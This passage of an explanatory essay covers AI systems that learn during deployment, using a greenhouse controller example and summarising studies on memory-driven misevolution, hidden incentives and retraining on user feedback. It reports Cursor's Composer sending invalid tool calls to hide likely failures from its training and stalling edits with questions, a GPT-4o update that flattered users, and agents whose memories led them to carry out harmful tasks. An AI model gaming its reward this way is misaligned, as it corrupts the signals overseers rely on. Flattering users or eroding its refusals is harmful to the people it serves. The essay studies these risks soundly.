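- Its weights can change while it runs, for example after every temperature reading.
- It can write notes to an external memory and read them later, with its weights fixed.
- Its recent experience can stay in its input, again with its weights fixed.
- Its developers can collect logs and retrain it from time to time.

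The controller can learn from experience to use the valve only if something opens the valve and the resulting cooling appears in the data. The model must also be able to represent the link between the two, and the result must improve the score.

Each condition can fail separately. Suppose the valve opens by accident on one hot afternoon in ten, and the log records temperatures and vent commands but not valve commands. Under the earlier probabilities, the house stays in range on 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63.5% of hot afternoons. A controller retrained on this log would slightly overestimate how well the vent works and learn nothing about mist.

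| Channel | What can open the valve | Where the cooling must appear | What the model needs | What makes the system use the valve more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates during use | Usually the controller itself | In the readings behind each update | An output for the valve | A reward that arrives soon enough for the update to count it |
| Notes in a memory | The controller, a person or another system | In a note that the system later retrieves | The ability to understand the note | Its existing objective, or notes that record success |
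| Experience in the input | The controller, recently enough for the record to fit | In the current input | Earlier training in learning from such records | Its existing objective |
| Retraining on logs | Anyone or anything whose actions reach the logs | In the logs, next to the valve command | A network that includes the valve, which engineers can add | The rule that scores or selects log entries |

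If the system reads text, a manual can replace both the trial and the data.

The harm to the neighbours does not meet two of the conditions, because without a gauge the water level is never recorded in the data, and the score does not include their loss. Learning during deployment would therefore tend to teach the controller what the valve is useful for but not what harm it does.

### Tests that go out of date

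The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety testing depends on frozen weights, which ensure that users get the same model that evaluators tested. If the weights change during use, the test report describes an earlier version of the model.

The essay imagines a coding assistant that learns ways to exploit software from conversations with security researchers. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. Nobody in the example attacks the assistant or means to change it. The essay argues that this could happen but offers no measurements.

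The essay treats memory as a smaller problem than changing weights, because people can delete a harmful document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Deletion helps, but a model's test results can still go out of date when its memory changes, even if its weights don't. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a memory of their own work on harmless tasks, then asked them to do harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than they had before getting the memory.

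In one version, the memory kept growing during use. With this memory, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful web tasks, compared with 37% without it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 22%, compared with 17%. When the researchers replaced the memory with neutral instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% and Claude 17%, so the content of the notes caused the increase. The notes described how to complete tasks but almost never when to stop. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

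Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a coding agent that summarized its own strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming problems. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

These agents probably learned nothing new about causing harm. The models already had that knowledge, and the notes made them more likely to act on it. Similarly, a language model running the greenhouse might know from the start that tanks run dry, but mist more freely after reading thirty of its own notes about successful cooling.

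### Hidden incentives

A change in how a system learns can also bring out behaviour that would always have raised its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can do better by changing the data they will receive later. Russell's social media algorithms, which can raise their scores by making users more predictable, are an example. The researchers call such an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to pursue it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

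Their simplest test with rewards is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward is

r = [1 if it cooperated last time] − [0.5 if it cooperates now] − 0.5.

Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. But on any given step, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, so a learner that counts only its current reward should defect. The designers wanted this short-sightedness because a learner that ignores the future has no reason to influence it. Ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

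Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward formula stayed the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. Even without an outer loop, a standard method called Q-learning, also set to ignore future rewards, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

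The researchers also simulated a news service in which each recommendation raises a user's interest in the topic and affects how often that type of user returns. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation's rules guaranteed some change in users, so the result shows only how much the outer loop added. Among equally accurate recommenders, the outer loop added to the change only when accuracy was above 60%, apparently because weaker recommenders could not benefit from the incentive.

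Moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step largely solved the problem in the simple game, because another learner then received the benefit of any cooperation. The same method did not work well in the news simulation.

In the greenhouse example, suppose a company trains twenty controllers to optimize only the next temperature reading, and every month replaces the worst four with copies of the best four. Misting at dawn does little for the next reading, but if it leaves the greenhouse cooler at noon, the monthly comparison will favour controllers that happen to do it. The designers could have tested one controller's training thoroughly and found no such tendency.

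### Products that retrain on their users

Simulations of recommenders can drift without any outer loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender that retrains after every round of recommendations. Its mix of users settled into a lasting imbalance between two groups, although neither was under-represented at the start.

Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer, on user feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can produce a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

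Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor's training system originally threw out any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the scoring.

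The broken calls met all four conditions. Composer presumably sent some by accident at first, and the missing penalty affected its training. The network could link difficult tasks with broken calls, and sending broken calls on those tasks scored better. This didn't require Composer to have an explicit model of Cursor's training system.

Testing before each release does not always catch such changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Results from the company's tests and a small user trial had looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. It believes several changes combined to cause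 the problem, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

### Robots that learn from their own work

Robots now improve a great deal from experience on the job. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots that shared one policy for each task. People first trained the policies by demonstration and correction, then only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. Average success on five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3% in tests on two robots that had supplied no training data. With all 96 robots, success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

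The method copies actions only from successful attempts. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds from shortly before the end of the attempt, finds similar moments in successful attempts, and trains on those more often. With 16 robots, removing this step reduced success at phone packing from 86.7% to 64.2%. More experience did not always help, since training with eight robots made the policy worse at two of the tasks.

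In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 robots to train a single policy on eight tasks, including making tea and restocking shelves. The policy reached an average score of 0.95 after four hours of shared practice. On the four longest tasks, its score rose from 0.79 before practice to 0.91.

Both methods keep learning close to the task. The first trains robots to imitate actions they have already taken. The second uses the actions in its data to learn how good different actions are. While the robots practise, it freezes the part of the policy that holds most of the policy's knowledge of images and language. Neither method would teach a robot to use an actuator that was never used in the training data.

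But the greenhouse controller could mist by accident and learn from the results. Suppose it opens the valve by chance on 10% of hot afternoons, and its developers repeatedly retrain it to imitate only the afternoons that stayed in range. If 95% of afternoons with mist stay in range and 60% of those without do, each round multiplies the odds of misting, initially 1 to 9, by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. After five rounds the controller mists on about 53% of hot afternoons, and after ten on about 92%. If it had never misted, this retraining would not have taught it to, because there would have been no afternoons with mist to imitate.

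### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Learning can also narrow a system's knowledge. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, explains that new training changes the same weights that store what a network already knows, so new lessons can overwrite old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it more than 35 years ago. Developers reduce it by mixing old data with new, or by training a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed.

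*The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) explores ways to make a language model naive about a subject so that it might produce fresh ideas. One way is to keep training the model on other material until it forgets the subject.

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. A controller that had adjusted its weights for ten summers before the valve arrived might therefore learn about mist more slowly than a new controller.

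A model can also lose knowledge it learned from its input. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, describes an experiment in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in their input. Ordinary models lost much of the first language after learning the second. A design called Hope, in which some weights change quickly during use and others slowly, kept nearly all of it.

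Forgetting is still not a dependable safeguard. Training on task records reinforces the knowledge that the task rewards, so other knowledge, including knowledge of harm, is likely to fade first. Shao and colleagues found this in an agent that trained itself to operate a computer. Before training, the agent avoided phishing websites and refused some harmful instructions. Afterward, it clicked on the websites and followed the instructions. A greenhouse model retrained every month on temperature records could similarly lose its knowledge of shared tanks while getting better at cooling.

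A model may also regain forgotten knowledge quickly. Marosi and Antal found that a language model's general progress can make up for missing data on a particular subject. They did not study forgetting itself, but a capable model might likewise need little new data to relearn a subject it had forgotten.

### Whether understanding has to be in the weights

Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn while its weights stay fixed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that real understanding of a new subject has to be in the weights. He imagines training a language model on data that contains no linear algebra and nothing derived from it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its input. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer and develop the subject further.

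Byrnes's reason is that a model processes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. If the weights contain none of these ideas, the model has to work them all out again for every token, and it may run out of layers before it finishes. The model can write notes, but Byrnes thinks these only add to the text it has to process. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the sixth.

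Byrnes's critics reply that writing removes the limit on the number of steps. The last layers can compute an idea and output it as words, which the first layers then process at the next token. With enough training, a model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers. *When Memories Get Good* proposes training models to do this by rewarding useful memories and penalizing long ones, but warns that the memories might become too dense for people to read. Byrnes answers that no text, however well written, could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never met linear algebra.

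Others think the question matters less in practice because large inputs, good retrieval and better models might be enough for most purposes, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents this case but suggests that learning from the input mostly recombines ideas the model already has.

According to Byrnes, nobody has run his experiment, but some researchers have built models that could support similar ones. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model trained only on material suitable for children up to about age 11, partly to find out whether text in the input extends a model's abilities or only brings out what it already knows. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930*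 (2026) reports that the researchers showed this model a few computer programs and asked it to write others. One task was to write a decoder for a simple cipher after seeing the encoder. That is much easier than Byrnes's test, because the decoder only has to shift letters in the opposite direction.

Single facts are easier to learn from the input than whole subjects. *KoAGE* (2026) tested language models on new Korean words. Commercial models could define only 11.1% of words that appeared after their training data ended. For words the models could not define, they gave an exact definition 25.8% of the time after seeing one example of use.

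Learning to use a misting valve is much more like learning a new word than learning a new branch of mathematics. People have already written about nearly everything an engineer is likely to connect to a building, so a language model would seldom have to learn a new subject to use a new actuator. Even if Byrnes is right, the limit he describes would protect few people from what a model could do with one.

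### Measuring knowledge outside the task

The studies of deployed systems do not show whether a specialized system's knowledge spreads beyond its domain. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains and tests on each task separately, and Wang and colleagues report results only for the eight tasks their robots practised. Both studies start from broadly pretrained models, so success at a new task would not prove that the knowledge came from deployment. The experiments with memories measured whether agents carried out harmful requests, not what they knew.

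Composer's broken tool calls are the closest case. Composer's behaviour came to depend on how Cursor selects training examples, which is not a fact about programming. But this was only one fact, it directly affected the score, and Composer may not be narrow. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that two later versions were built on Kimi K2.5, a general language model.

In a better test, researchers would train a controller only on temperature, then connect the valve and let the controller learn for a summer. Every week, they could offer a copy of the controller bets about the water level, as Richens and colleagues did to recover transition probabilities, and compare its choices with those of a controller that had the same initial training but no valve. Without a gauge, the controller could learn about the tank only from afternoons when it opened the valve and the house stayed hot.
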